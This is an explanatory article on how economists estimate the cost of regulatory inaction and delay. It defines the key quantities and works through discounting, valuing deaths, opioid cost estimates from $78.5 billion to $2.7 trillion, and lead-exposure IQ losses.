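# Estimating the Costs of Regulatory Inaction on Emerging Technology Risks

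## What it means to put a price on regulating late

The cost of regulatory inaction is the loss people bear because a government left a harmful product or practice unregulated or weakly regulated when a better rule was available. Economists, epidemiologists and lawyers have tried to measure that loss for leaded petrol, prescription opioids, social media and financial derivatives, all of which spread widely before regulators seriously restricted them. Some added up hospital bills and lost wages, while others compared places with and without a rule. People who want early rules for advanced artificial intelligence now cite these cases as evidence that waiting is expensive, although the harms they fear most from AI have not happened.

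The *cost of inaction* is the net loss from having no rule, or a weak one, compared with a stated alternative rule. The *cost of delay* is the part of that loss that a stated earlier start date would have avoided. A claim that late regulation of a drug cost a trillion dollars is not very informative unless the claimant specifies the alternative rule and the year it should have begun.

### Where the idea came from

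The modern literature grew out of European environmental policy. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains histories by specialists of fourteen hazards, including radiation, asbestos and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that thin the ozone layer. The Agency asked each author to date the early warnings, trace how regulators responded, and describe the costs and benefits that followed. The early warnings dated from 1896 for radiation injuries and 1898 for asbestos. In the preface, the Agency's director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, explained that the costs of failing to act escape notice because they are vaguer, come later and are spread over many people, whereas the costs of prevention are tangible, come soon and fall on people who know they are paying them.

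Monetary estimates became prominent after environment ministers from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked in 2004 for more analysis of what inaction costs. In response, Johnstone, Hascic and Jones (2008) reviewed problems from air pollution to tuna fishing in *Costs of Inaction on Environmental Policy Challenges*. They equated the cost of inaction with the benefits side of a cost-benefit analysis, which is the harm a control would have prevented, before subtracting what the control costs. Andersen and Clubb used the same definition in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*, a chapter of the Agency's second *Late lessons* volume (2013). Johnstone and colleagues wrote that these gross estimates cannot guide a government's priorities unless the costs of intervening are also counted.

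In the United States, the Center for Progressive Reform (2009), a group of legal scholars who favour stronger regulation, complained specifically about delay. It pointed out that the White House reports to Congress each year on the costs and benefits of federal rules but had never reported the costs of issuing them late. Freeman (2009), in *New CPR Papers on Dysfunctional Regulatory Agencies, Costs of Delayed Regulations*, recounted one of the group's examples, a mercury rule on which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had worked for almost two decades.

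The Center for Progressive Reform later estimated the harm from individual delays. Its 2012 table, *The Administration's Failure to Adopt Needed Regulatory Safeguards in a Timely Way*, estimates that delaying a new ozone standard by two years and eight months causes between 4,000 and 11,467 early deaths. The calculation multiplies 1,500 to 4,300 deaths a year by the length of the delay, so anyone can check it. It assumes that the full yearly benefit would have begun on the planned date, though polluters take years to comply with an air-quality standard, and it doesn't subtract the cost of complying. Both choices raise the estimate. However, the Center could quantify the effects of delay for only two of its twelve rules, which lowers its overall estimate of the harm. For most of the others, it recorded that no data were available.

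### Three quantities that go by one name

People arguing about late regulation tend to confuse three quantities that can differ by a factor of ten or more. The *total burden* is all the harm from a product, compared with a world without it. The *avoidable burden* is the part of the total that a real, imperfect rule could have prevented. The part of the avoidable burden due to delay is narrower still, covering only the years between when regulators could have acted and when they did.

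An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a product kills 1,000 people a year for thirty years. The best available rule would prevent 300 of those deaths each year and cost makers and users $0.5 billion a year. Regulators adopt it at the end of year thirty, five years after they could have. Each death prevented is valued at $5 million.

| Quantity | Compared with | Deaths | Value |
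|---|---|---|---|
| Total burden | a world without the product | 30,000 | $150 billion |
| Avoidable burden | the rule in force for all thirty years | 9,000 | $45 billion |
| Part due to delay | the rule in force five years earlier | 1,500 | $7.5 billion, or $5 billion after the rule's own cost |

Only the $5 billion figure measures what the five years of waiting cost, though every figure in the table is correct and a campaigner could honestly quote any of them. The $45 billion figure is based on a rule taking effect on the first day of sales, when nobody would have had evidence to justify one.

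The general recipe for the last line is as follows. For each year of the delay, take the harm without the rule, subtract the harm with it, put a money value on the difference, and subtract the costs that the rule would have imposed. Then mark each year's result down to a common date and add them up. For a delay of *n* years:

D = Σ [ v × (H₀(t) − H₁(t)) − C(t) ] / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over t = 0, 1, …, n − 1

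Here D is the cost of delay, H₀(t) the harm in year *t* without the rule, H₁(t) the harm with it, v the money value of one unit of harm, C(t) the cost of the rule in that year, and r the discount rate. In the example, v is $5 million, the difference in harm is 300 deaths a year, C is $0.5 billion a year and n is 5, so D is $5 billion if r is zero. Summing the same expression over all thirty years gives $30 billion, the cost of inaction counted from the first day of sales.

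Two features of the formula cause trouble in practice. First, the harm in year *t* has to include all harm from that year's exposure, even harm that appears decades later. This is difficult for lead because, as Andersen and Clubb note, the wind lifts lead that settled on the soil years ago back into the air. Second, D can be negative, meaning that delay saved money, if the rule costs more than the harm it prevents. A gross estimate like the OECD's, which leaves out C, cannot fall below zero unless the rule itself does damage, so it cannot be used to determine whether waiting was a mistake.

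### The world nobody observed

Analysts can observe at most one of the two harm terms in the formula. They have to estimate the other by constructing a *counterfactual*, the world that would have existed under the alternative rule. Most disagreements about the size of an estimate are about how analysts constructed the counterfactual.

Johnstone and colleagues distinguished three meanings of "inaction": no policy at all, existing policies continuing at their present strength, and governments also carrying out what they have promised. They used the second as their baseline, for the practical reason that it gives governments credit for what they have done but not for pledges. They conceded that no policy at all might be the right baseline for a newly discovered hazard, such as CFCs in the 1970s.

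Estimating the cost of regulating late also requires defining the alternative. Their analysis considers two. One is the efficient rule, which is strict up to the point where further tightening would cost as much as the harm it prevents. Comparing late regulation with this rule gives the avoidable burden. The other is a world with no human contribution to the damage, which gives the total burden. They regarded both as legitimate, but a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell which one was used.

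Andersen and Clubb mix the two in their own estimate for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty of the late 1980s under which countries phased out CFCs and related chemicals. These gases also warm the climate, and in 1990 their effect equalled that of 7.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Andersen and Clubb assumed that without the treaty production would have grown by 3% a year. They concluded that the treaty had kept about 215 billion tonnes out of the atmosphere over two decades, worth €2,150 billion at €10 a tonne. But emissions that start at 7.5 billion tonnes and grow by 3% a year total almost exactly 215 billion from 1990 to 2010. The figure therefore seems to include all the projected emissions, without subtracting the gases that factories and old refrigerators went on releasing after the treaty came into force. It also depends on the growth assumption, since with no growth the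 total is about 158 billion tonnes.

The cost of delay is the difference in outcomes between acting late and taking the same action now. In a version of their review for ministers, Johnstone and colleagues quoted a model by Kemfert and Schumacher in which climate damage reaches 23% of world output in 2100 if governments adopt no new policies, and about 15% if they wait until 2030 and then hold warming to 2°C. The gap of about eight points is what late action saves compared with no action, not the cost of waiting. To find the cost of waiting, one would have to run the model again with the same measures starting at once and compare that result with the 15%.

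People's behaviour also depends on when regulation arrives. Households and firms adapt to a hazard, so assuming they never will overstates the cost of inaction, while assuming they adapt perfectly and for free understates it. People also adapt to rules. Economists call it *substitution* when a rule restricts one product and users or sellers move to another, which may be worse. One chapter of the Agency's 2001 volume concerns MTBE, an additive that replaced lead in petrol and later contaminated groundwater. An estimate of what earlier controls on lead would have saved ought to allow for some of that contamination arriving earlier too.

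### Valuing a prevented death

When a technology kills people, v usually accounts for most of the money in an estimate. The standard figure is the *value of a statistical life*, the money value given to preventing one expected death, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks or accept for taking them. Suppose that 10,000 workers each demand an extra $550 a year to take a job with an additional one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death. Together they accept $5.5 million for one expected death. This is the sum of their payments for a small risk, not the price of any particular worker's life, and nobody knows who will die. American authorities derived about the same figure, $5.5 million in 1999 prices, from studies of wages in dangerous jobs. The European Commission settled on €1.4 million in 2000 prices, so a rule preventing the same number of deaths was valued several times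 more highly in the United States than in the European Union.

The main alternative to valuing deaths is valuing the years of life lost. Andersen and Clubb observe that a typical road victim loses thirty or forty years, and a typical victim of air pollution perhaps only a few. Valuing life-years captures this difference, but critics object that it makes an old person's death count for less. The Commission compromised by cutting its figure for air pollution to about €1 million. When American officials proposed something similar, opponents called it a "senior death discount" and there was a fierce public outcry. There is also a technical dispute over whether the last years of life deserve a lower value because health is failing, or a higher one because few remain.

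For Europe's air pollution, the choice between valuing deaths and valuing lost years of life moved the estimated yearly cost from €276 billion, about 3% of the economy of the then 25 member states, to €427 billion, close to 5%. The Commission's analysts reported both figures and left ministers to choose. The choice mattered little there because either figure was large compared with the cost of control, but in other cases it can change whether a rule appears worthwhile. Suppose the victims of the invented product were elderly people with five years left to live. If $5 million stands for forty lost years, one year is worth $125,000 and each prevented death $625,000. The rule would then prevent harm worth under $0.2 billion a year at a cost of $0.5 billion, and five years of delay would appear to have saved about $1.6 billion, even though the rule and the number of deaths are the same as before.

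### Discounting

The *discount rate* is the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. At 1.3% a year, $100 of harm a century from now counts as about $27 today, and at 2.8% it counts as about $6.

Textbooks give two reasons for doing this. People prefer to have things sooner, partly because they may not live to enjoy them later, and people in a growing economy will be richer, so that an extra dollar will mean less to them. A formula known as the Ramsey rule adds the two together:

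r = ρ + μg

where ρ is the rate of pure time preference (impatience), g is the expected growth rate, and μ expresses how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people grow richer. Nicholas Stern, in his 2007 review of climate change for the British government, argued that a society has no business being impatient in the way a mortal investor is. He set ρ at 0.1%, just enough to allow for the small chance that society itself comes to an end, and expected growth to average 1.3%. Johnstone and colleagues and Andersen and Clubb both reproduce his test of what happens when ρ rises and everything else stays put:

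| Impatience (ρ) | Discount rate | Cost of inaction on climate change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 14.7% |
| 0.5% | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| 1.0% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 1.5% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Raising the discount rate by one and a half percentage points divides the cost by three and a half. (By the Ramsey rule, the rate in the top row should be 1.4%, but both sources print 1.3%.) Andersen and Clubb label the last column as a share of GDP. Johnstone and colleagues define the unit more exactly as the equivalent loss of consumption per person, found by comparing the path consumption would follow without climate damage with the lower path it follows with damage. Stern put the cost of stabilising greenhouse gases at around 1% of GDP a year, so even the bottom row seems to justify acting. But the comparison is rough, because stabilisation would have prevented only part of the damage.

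Stern's critics thought his discount rate was too low. William Nordhaus ran his own climate model with Stern's assumptions and found that the best carbon price for 2005 was $159 per tonne of carbon. With his preferred assumptions, in which ρ starts at 3% and falls to 1% over three centuries, it was $17. Nordhaus holds that the rate should be based on how people actually behave in markets, while Stern holds that it is an ethical choice about what we owe future generations. More data will not settle that disagreement, which is a reason to distrust any estimate of long-delayed harm that uses only one rate. Setting the rate to zero does not solve the problem either. Cameron Hepburn, in the OECD's *Use of Discount Rates in the Estimation of the Costs of Inaction* (2007), called a zero rate illogical and its results perverse. With a zero rate, for example, any tiny benefit that lasts for ever would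 justify any sacrifice now.

The effect of discounting depends on the gap between exposure and harm. In the invented example the deaths come promptly, and discounting at 3% only lowers the cost of delay from $5 billion to $4.7 billion. If the same deaths came thirty years after exposure, as asbestos cancers often do, the figure would drop to about $0.6 billion, and at 10% it would turn negative. American economists used 10% when they valued the earnings that children lose to lead, and got 8 cents per gram of lead in 1983 prices. A European study that did not discount got €5.90 in 2004 prices. Andersen and Clubb argue that deaths are partly exempt from discounting because the value of a statistical life rises as people grow richer. This cancels the growth term in the Ramsey rule and leaves only the small term for impatience.

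A higher discount rate increases the present value of past harm, the opposite of its effect on future harm. To express a loss from 1975 in today's terms, an analyst compounds it forward at that rate.

### Four histories in dates

The formula also needs a starting year, but the year when regulators could have acted is rarely documented. The year of the first warning is the earliest defensible choice and usually produces the largest cost estimate.

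Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. In October 1924 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and in May 1925 scientists at a conference called by the US Surgeon General warned of a danger to the wider public. Use then spread around the world for half a century. The EPA issued its first phase-down rule in 1973 and tightened it sharply in 1985, and a full ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. The European Union introduced a limit in 1981 and a ban in 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

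The US Food and Drug Administration approved the opioid painkiller OxyContin in December 1995, and Purdue Pharma began selling it in 1996. By 2000 officials in Maine and Appalachia were reporting widespread abuse, and in 2001 the drug's label gained a stronger warning. Opioid prescribing kept rising until about 2012. In 2010 and 2011 Florida passed laws against "pill mills", clinics that sold prescriptions for cash. The Drug Enforcement Administration tightened federal control of hydrocodone, the most widely prescribed opioid, in October 2014, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published prescribing guidelines in March 2016.

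Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006, and Instagram followed in October 2010. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors that social media could harm adolescents. Newspapers published Facebook's internal research on teenage girls in September 2021, and the US Surgeon General issued an advisory in May 2023. Britain's design code for children's data took effect in September 2020, with a one-year grace period. The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, and Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect in December 2025.

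Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, and banks trade many of them privately, outside exchanges. The investigative arm of the US Congress warned of gaps in their regulation in May 1994. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, proposed examining whether the private market needed rules. Congress instead exempted most of that market from regulation in December 2000, and it grew rapidly until the crisis of September 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act brought it under regulation in July 2010, and the first requirements to settle common contracts through a central clearing house took effect in March 2013.

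## Adding up the total bill: opioids

The usual way to price a harmful product is the *cost-of-illness* method, which estimates what the harm cost in a single year. The analyst counts the deaths and cases of illness, estimates which services those people used and how much work they missed, then prices each item and adds them up. Government economists have done this several times for opioids in the United States, and their total rose about 34-fold, from $78.5 billion for 2013 to $2.7 trillion for 2023. Opioid overdose deaths only tripled over that period. OnPoint Analytics' *The Cost of Opioid Abuse* (2018), a consultancy's review of the estimates, reports 25,052 for 2013, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2024) provisionally counted 81,083 for 2023. Most of the remaining growth came from changes in what the economists counted and how they priced it.

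### The method, using the 2013 figures

Florence, Luo and colleagues (2016), all federal employees, produced the $78.5 billion figure in *The Economic Burden of Prescription Opioid Overdose, Abuse and Dependence*. They started with the 16,235 overdose deaths involving prescription opioids recorded on death certificates and an estimated 1.9 million people abusing or dependent on the drugs, based on a national household survey.

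To estimate the cost of medical care, the economists matched each insured patient diagnosed with opioid abuse to a patient without the diagnosis who was similar in age, sex, other illnesses and past medical spending. Over the next twelve months, the diagnosed patients cost between $13,743 and $17,052 more, depending on the type of insurance. Multiplying these differences by the number of people with each type gave $26.1 billion, and treatment paid for outside insurance added $2.8 billion. For crime, the economists assigned prescription opioids a $7.7 billion share of government spending on drug offences. For lost work, they assumed that dependence cuts a man's output by 17% and a woman's by 18%. Adding the lost output of prisoners brought the total for lost work to $20.4 billion. Finally, they valued each death at the pay and household work the person would have contributed over a normal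 lifespan, which was about $1.3 million per death and $21.5 billion in all.

Some errors make the total too low, and others may make it too high. The survey misses prisoners and homeless people, who have high rates of addiction, and the total leaves out the suffering of families. But the calculation assumes that people with an addiction would otherwise have worked and earned as much as the average American, which may overstate their lost earnings. Matching also cannot rule out that the diagnosed patients differed from the others in ways that insurance records do not show.

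### Pricing deaths: from $78.5 billion to $504 billion

In 2017 the White House released a report by its Council of Economic Advisers that put the cost for 2015 at $504 billion, or 2.8% of GDP. The costs of addiction other than deaths barely moved. As The Georgia Straight reported, the Council allowed $30,000 for each of 2.4 million people, about $72 billion, compared with $57 billion in the estimate for 2013. Almost all the growth came from the death component, which went from $21.5 billion to $431.7 billion. Four changes account for it:

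| Change between the two estimates | Deaths counted | Effect on the death component |
|---|---|---|
| Adding heroin and other illicit opioids | 16,235 to 25,052 | × 1.54 |
| More deaths between 2013 and 2015 | 25,052 to about 33,100 | × 1.32 |
| Correcting for death certificates that omit the opioid | about 33,100 to 41,033 | × 1.24 |
| Pricing a death at $10.5 million instead of $1.3 million | no change | × 7.9 |

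Together these changes multiply the component by 20. The last one, from lost earnings to the value of a statistical life, has a far larger effect than the other three combined. The Council also let the value vary with age, and since most victims were between 25 and 55, the average was above the $9.6 million that the Department of Transportation recommends. Using values that did not vary with age, from $5.4 million to $13.4 million, the Council estimated the death component at $221.6 billion to $549.8 billion, as quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Estimated Economic Impact of Illegal Opioid Use and Opioid-Related Overdose Deaths*.

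Using the value of a statistical life to price deaths is defensible. Lost earnings make the death of a retired person worth almost nothing, and federal agencies use the value of a statistical life when they weigh new rules. But because the method changed, the $78.5 billion and $504 billion estimates can't be read as a trend. Altarum, a health research group, kept to the older approach and estimated $95 billion for 2016. In *The potential societal benefit of eliminating the opioid crisis exceeds $95 billion*, it attributed most of the gap between its estimate and the $504 billion to the value of a statistical life.

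The Council repeated its method for 2018 and estimated the cost at $696 billion, as reported in the White House's *The Full Cost of the Opioid Crisis* (2019). This time the increase mostly reflects more deaths, which had risen by about two-fifths since 2015.

### Pricing lost quality of life

A CDC team estimated a much higher total of $1.02 trillion for 2017, when there were about as many opioid deaths as in 2018. In *The Economic Burden of Opioid Use Disorder and Fatal Opioid Overdose*, Florence, Luo and Rice valued 47,600 deaths at $10.1 million each, or $481 billion. They then added $390 billion for the reduced quality of life of 2.1 million people with opioid use disorder (the clinical term for opioid abuse or dependence), which the Council had not counted.

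The calculation starts from a survey in which 1,178 members of the American public rated life with the disorder on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). The ratings depended on whether the person was injecting drugs, misusing prescriptions or in treatment. The economists sorted the 2.1 million people into these groups and multiplied each group's loss in quality of life by $517,324, the value of one year in full health implied by federal guidelines. The average loss is about $183,000 per person per year.

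Using other questionnaires, given to people in treatment for addiction, changed the total to between $820 billion and $1,073 billion. The total varied more with the value assigned to a life, from $556 billion with the low value in the federal guidelines to $1,480 billion with the high one.

Luo, Li and Florence (2021), in *State-Level Economic Costs of Opioid Use Disorder and Fatal Opioid Overdose*, used these results to estimate costs of $221,219 per case of opioid use disorder and $11.5 million per fatal overdose, and applied them to 38 states and the District of Columbia. The cost per resident ranged from $1,204 in Hawaii to $7,247 in West Virginia. Because they used the same unit costs for every state, the differences reflect only the rates of opioid use disorder and fatal overdose.

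### Rebuilding the $2.7 trillion

In the White House's *The Staggering Cost of the Illicit Opioid Epidemic in the United States* (2025), the Council estimates the cost for 2023 by scaling up the costs in the CDC's 2017 study for inflation and for changes in deaths and cases. The total is 9.7% of GDP. Deaths make up 41% of it, lost quality of life 49%, and health care, lost work and crime the other 10%.

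The Council adjusted the value of a statistical life for inflation to $13.0 million, which gives $971 billion for 74,702 deaths. Its published figure for deaths is $1.11 trillion, about $139 billion more, or $1.9 million per death. The difference matches the CDC's 2017 allowance for lost earnings and medical care at the time of death, adjusted by the same inflation factor.

This component probably counts much of the same loss twice, because it adds lost earnings to the amount people would pay to avoid a risk of dying, and people presumably consider the income they would lose when they decide on that amount. It also counts too few deaths. The Council presented 74,702 as the number of Americans killed by opioids, but according to Good Morning America, which reported the CDC's data, that is the number of deaths involving synthetic opioids such as fentanyl. Counting all 81,083 opioid deaths would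 raise the component to about $1.2 trillion.

For quality of life, the Council used a single rating of 0.626 for everyone with the disorder and a value of $624,410 for a healthy year. It put the loss at $234,478 per person and multiplied by 5.7 million people to get $1.34 trillion. Here are the five estimates side by side:

| Year | Total | Deaths counted | Price per death | Lost quality of life |
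|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $78.5 billion | 16,235, prescription opioids only | $1.3 million | left out |
| 2015 | $504 billion | 41,033, all opioids, corrected upwards | $10.5 million | left out |
| 2017 | $1.02 trillion | 47,600, all opioids | $11.5 million | $390 billion |
| 2018 | $696 billion | all opioids | similar to 2015 | left out |
| 2023 | $2.7 trillion | 74,702, synthetic opioids | $14.9 million | $1.34 trillion |

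If the Council had included only the kinds of cost in the 2013 study, its total for 2023 would have been about $416 billion. The other $2.3 trillion is the value placed on lost lives and reduced quality of life. These losses are real, but they are not money that people spent or lost in wages.

### The number of people with the disorder

The estimated total grew by about $1.7 trillion between 2017 and 2023. Inflation accounts for roughly $0.3 trillion of this and additional deaths for $0.4 trillion. The remaining $1.0 trillion comes from an increase in people with opioid use disorder, from 2.1 million to 5.7 million.

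Much of that rise comes from a change in who was asked about addiction. Before 2021, SAMHSA, the federal agency that runs the survey, told people who took opioids as prescribed to skip those questions. According to DB Recovery Resources' *Survey change sheds light on iatrogenic OUD*, the estimate was 1.6 million people in 2019 and 6.1 million in 2022, after SAMHSA began asking everyone. SAMHSA warns that its 2021 estimates are not comparable with earlier ones. The Council compared 2017 with 2023 without mentioning the change.

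It is disputed whether the new count is better than the old one. Kolodny and Bohler argue in *Screened Out* (2024) that the old survey missed a large group of Americans who were addicted to drugs their doctors prescribed. If they are right, the 2023 count is better and the CDC's total for 2017 was far too low. With 5.7 million cases, that total would have been about $1.8 trillion. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, replied in *Dr. Kolodny's New Math* that the new count classifies people with chronic pain as addicted. On either view, the disorder spread much more slowly than the totals suggest.

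The change also makes the price put on lost quality of life less reliable. That price comes from research in which members of the public rated the quality of life of people who inject opioids, misuse them or are in treatment for addiction. The Council applied an average from that research to everyone in the new count, including patients who take their pills as directed and may have much milder symptoms, without justifying the choice.

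### Why none of these totals is a cost of delay

Each of the five totals is a total burden, measured against a world in which nobody misuses opioids, which no regulator could have achieved. None is based on a specific alternative rule or a date when one would have taken effect. OnPoint Analytics gives 8,050 opioid overdose deaths for 1999, when OxyContin had been on sale for only three years.

The totals also leave out the pain relief that opioids provide. Florence and colleagues acknowledged in their 2013 study that nobody had a full accounting of both the benefits and the costs of prescription opioids. Stricter prescribing also causes harm. According to *The burden of acute pain in the U.S*, doctors wrote about 250 million opioid prescriptions in 2012 and fewer than 150 million in 2020, and largely replaced them with less effective drugs. The same article puts the yearly cost of pain at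 $436 billion in medical care and $487 billion in lost work. Subtracting those sums from the opioid bill would be wrong, because they cover all pain and opioids relieve only part of it. The relevant quantity is the extra pain that a particular rule would cause. *The Economic burden of opioid-related serious adverse events* comes closer to measuring this by estimating the cost of undertreated acute pain alongside the harms of prescription opioids.

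Synthetic opioids, mostly illicit fentanyl, were involved in 92% of opioid deaths in 2023. A tighter prescribing rule in 2001 would not have stopped smugglers, but it might have left fewer people addicted when fentanyl arrived. The Council had included heroin deaths in 2017 because research traced the rise in heroin use to prescription opioids. Yet OnPoint Analytics notes that deaths from heroin and fentanyl rose sharply after Purdue replaced OxyContin in 2010 with a version that was harder to abuse. A restriction imposed after many people are dependent may therefore push some of them to more dangerous drugs, while an earlier one might have prevented their dependence. A national total combines the two effects, so some economists instead compare states that required special triplicate prescription forms with states that did not.

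The 2023 estimate also differs from the cost of delay in timing. It includes a year of costs for everyone who had the disorder in 2023, whether it began that year or twenty years earlier, while the cost of delay counts harm by the year of exposure. Florence and colleagues acknowledged in both studies that a lifetime cost per new case would be better, but that the data to calculate one did not exist.

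The White House did once compare the crisis with an explicit alternative. In 2019 the Council extended the earlier upward trend in monthly deaths and calculated that almost 30,000 fewer people died from January 2017 to March 2019 than if the trend had continued, a difference it valued at $326 billion. But the Council did not show that any particular policy caused the difference, and the improvement did not last, with opioid deaths reaching 84,181 in 2022.

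### How the totals entered politics

When the Council's first report came out, Conversable Economist's *Adding Monetary Costs of Lost Lives to the Opioid Crisis* (2017) observed that a larger dollar estimate can justify giving a problem more attention. In 2025, the Council compared its new total with the cost of the tariffs President Trump had announced on Canada, Mexico and China, partly on the ground that fentanyl was entering from abroad. It wrote that $2.7 trillion "dwarfs" even pessimistic estimates of what the tariffs would cost, such as Goldman Sachs' 0.4% of GDP. A White House spokesman told Fox News that "the costs of standing idly by" clearly outweighed the costs of acting.

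That comparison would make sense only if tariffs ended opioid deaths and addiction. On the Council's figures, tariffs that cost 0.4% of GDP would have to cut the opioid burden by about 4% to pay for themselves. That is a modest reduction, but the Council did not estimate whether tariffs would achieve it. It looks doubtful that tariffs on Canada would. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that customs data showed Canada playing almost no role in fentanyl smuggling, and that overdose deaths were already falling steeply before the tariffs began.

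Estimates of the total cost kept growing while deaths fell. The consultancy Avalere projected 2017 figures forward to 2024 and estimated a total of $4 trillion, or nearly $700,000 for each person with opioid use disorder, according to Axios' *Opioid use disorder costs almost $700K per case* (2025). The CDC's *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (2026) shows that the death rate from drug overdoses fell by 26% in 2024, and the rate for synthetic opioids by 36%.

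## Reconstructing past exposure: leaded petrol and asbestos

Analysts can count opioid overdose deaths from death certificates, but harm from lead seldom leaves such a record. A child with moderately raised blood lead usually has no symptoms and may lose a few IQ points, but nobody can observe the loss because nobody knows what the child would otherwise have scored. Researchers therefore estimate how much lead people absorbed, apply a *dose-response curve* (a formula that turns an amount of exposure into an amount of harm), and multiply by the number of people at each level of exposure.

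*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of this kind, that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead exposure in early childhood, an average of 2.6 points each.

### Estimating blood lead back to 1940

Since 1976 a federal health survey has measured lead in the blood of representative samples of American children. McFarland and colleagues sorted the results for 11,616 children aged one to five into seven bands, from under 5 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) to 30 or more. In 2015, American health authorities wanted doctors to follow up children with levels of 5 µg/dL or more, and they have since lowered that threshold to 3.5. The survey did not run between 1980 and 1988 or in the mid-1990s, so the researchers filled each gap by drawing a straight line between the results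 on either side.

For 1940 to 1975 they had no national blood tests at all and predicted exposure from petrol sales. The Bureau of Mines had recorded how much leaded petrol Americans used each year. For each band, the researchers fitted an equation relating the share of children in the band to petrol consumption between 1976 and 1993, then put the earlier consumption figures into it. They tried a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic each time and kept whichever fitted best. For the lowest band the result was:

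share of children under 5 µg/dL = 0.87 − (7.94 × 10⁻⁶)L + (1.77 × 10⁻¹¹)L²

where L is the year's consumption of leaded petrol. The equation accounts for 93% of the variation in the years used to fit it. That is less impressive than it sounds, since both series fell steeply over the same period and would have matched well in any case. The weak point is the assumption that blood lead rose with petrol use in the 1950s and 1960s along the same path by which it later fell. In its favour, McFarland and colleagues cite evidence from many countries that the rise and the fall were about equal in size. Lead that had settled in city soil by the 1980s could make the equation overstate exposure in earlier decades, while lead paint and pipes, which it ignores, could make it understate the worst cases.

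The last step was to apply each birth year's mix of bands to the people born that year who were alive in 2015. About 170 million of them, more than half the population, had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL as small children, including 100% of those born from 1966 to 1975.

### From blood lead to IQ points

The curve comes from *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005), which pooled seven studies that followed 1,333 children from birth or infancy to between five and ten years old. Each doubling of blood lead was associated with a loss of 1.88 IQ points (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.59). Because the loss is per doubling, the first few micrograms do the most damage, and going from 5 to 10 µg/dL lowers a child's IQ as much as going from 10 to 20.

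In 2009 the economist Elise Gould replaced this curve with three straight lines, which are easier to apply. *Intelligence gain and social cost savings attributable to environmental lead exposure reduction* gives the loss per child as 0.54 points for each µg/dL between 2 and 10, 0.19 between 10 and 20, and 0.11 between 20 and 30. McFarland and colleagues applied Gould's lines to the midpoint of each band. The table approximates their calculation, counting losses from 2 µg/dL upwards and using their figure of 7.4 points for the top band.

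| Childhood blood lead (µg/dL) | People alive in 2015 | IQ points lost per person | Points lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 130.8 million | 0.3 | 35 million |
| 5 to 9.9 | 71.0 million | 3.0 | 211 million |
| 10 to 14.9 | 45.0 million | 4.8 | 216 million |
| 15 to 19.9 | 29.0 million | 5.7 | 166 million |
| 20 to 24.9 | 15.6 million | 6.5 | 101 million |
| 25 to 29.9 | 5.2 million | 7.0 | 37 million |
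| 30 or more | 4.7 million | 7.4 | 35 million |
| All | 301.3 million | 2.7 | 801 million |

The result is within 3% of the published 824 million. The published average is 2.6 points because it divides by the whole population, including about 17 million people born before 1940 whose exposure the researchers did not estimate. Children with the most lead in their blood contribute little to the total. Over half of it comes from people with levels between 5 and 15 µg/dL, which were ordinary at the time. The average loss was 4.8 points for people born from 1961 to 1965, 5.9 for those born from 1966 to 1970, and 5.7 for those born from 1971 to 1975.

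### What the 824 million points measure

The figure is the total burden of lead from all sources. It compares Americans' actual childhood exposure with almost no exposure, and a blood test cannot distinguish petrol lead from paint lead. By the study's own equation, 13% of children would still have exceeded 5 µg/dL without any leaded petrol.

It also covers only people who were alive in 2015, so it leaves out those who had already died, however much lead they had absorbed. McFarland and colleagues project that the total will fall to 709 million points by 2030 because the most exposed generations will be dying off, not because anyone will have recovered. A cost of delay would not shrink in this way, because it counts harm by the year of exposure.

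The published margins of error are narrow, for example plus or minus 2.8 million on the 170 million people above 5 µg/dL. They cover sampling error in the blood surveys but not uncertainty in the curve relating blood lead to IQ. Applying the confidence interval from the pooled studies gives a total loss of about 510 million to 1.14 billion IQ points, so the published figure of 824,097,690 is far more precise than the evidence supports.

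The paper does not estimate how much earlier regulation might have saved, but its tables allow a rough illustration. About 20.8 million people born from 1966 to 1970 lost 5.9 points each, or 123 million in all, and 20.3 million born from 1971 to 1975 lost 5.7 each, or 116 million. Together they lost about 239 million points, 29% of the total, which is the most an earlier phase-out could have saved these two groups on this curve.

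A realistic earlier phase-out would have saved much less. If the whole decline in blood lead had happened ten years sooner, people born from 1966 to 1970 would have had roughly the exposure of those born from 1976 to 1980, 99% of whom still exceeded 5 µg/dL. Those born from 1971 to 1975 would have had roughly the exposure of the 1981 to 1985 group, 73% of whom exceeded that level. Even if everyone above 5 µg/dL had been in the band just above it, the two groups would still have lost more than 100 million IQ points, so the earlier decline would have saved them at most about 130 million. The assumed date also favours the regulators' critics, because the phase-out owed a good deal to catalytic converters, which need unleaded petrol and which carmakers did not yet fit in the 1960s.

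### The dispute over the curve

In the table's calculation, about 84% of the lost points come from the part of the curve below 10 µg/dL, including 39% from the part below 5. At these levels, it is hardest to separate the effect of lead from the effects of poverty, old housing and parents' education, which tend to correlate with lead exposure.

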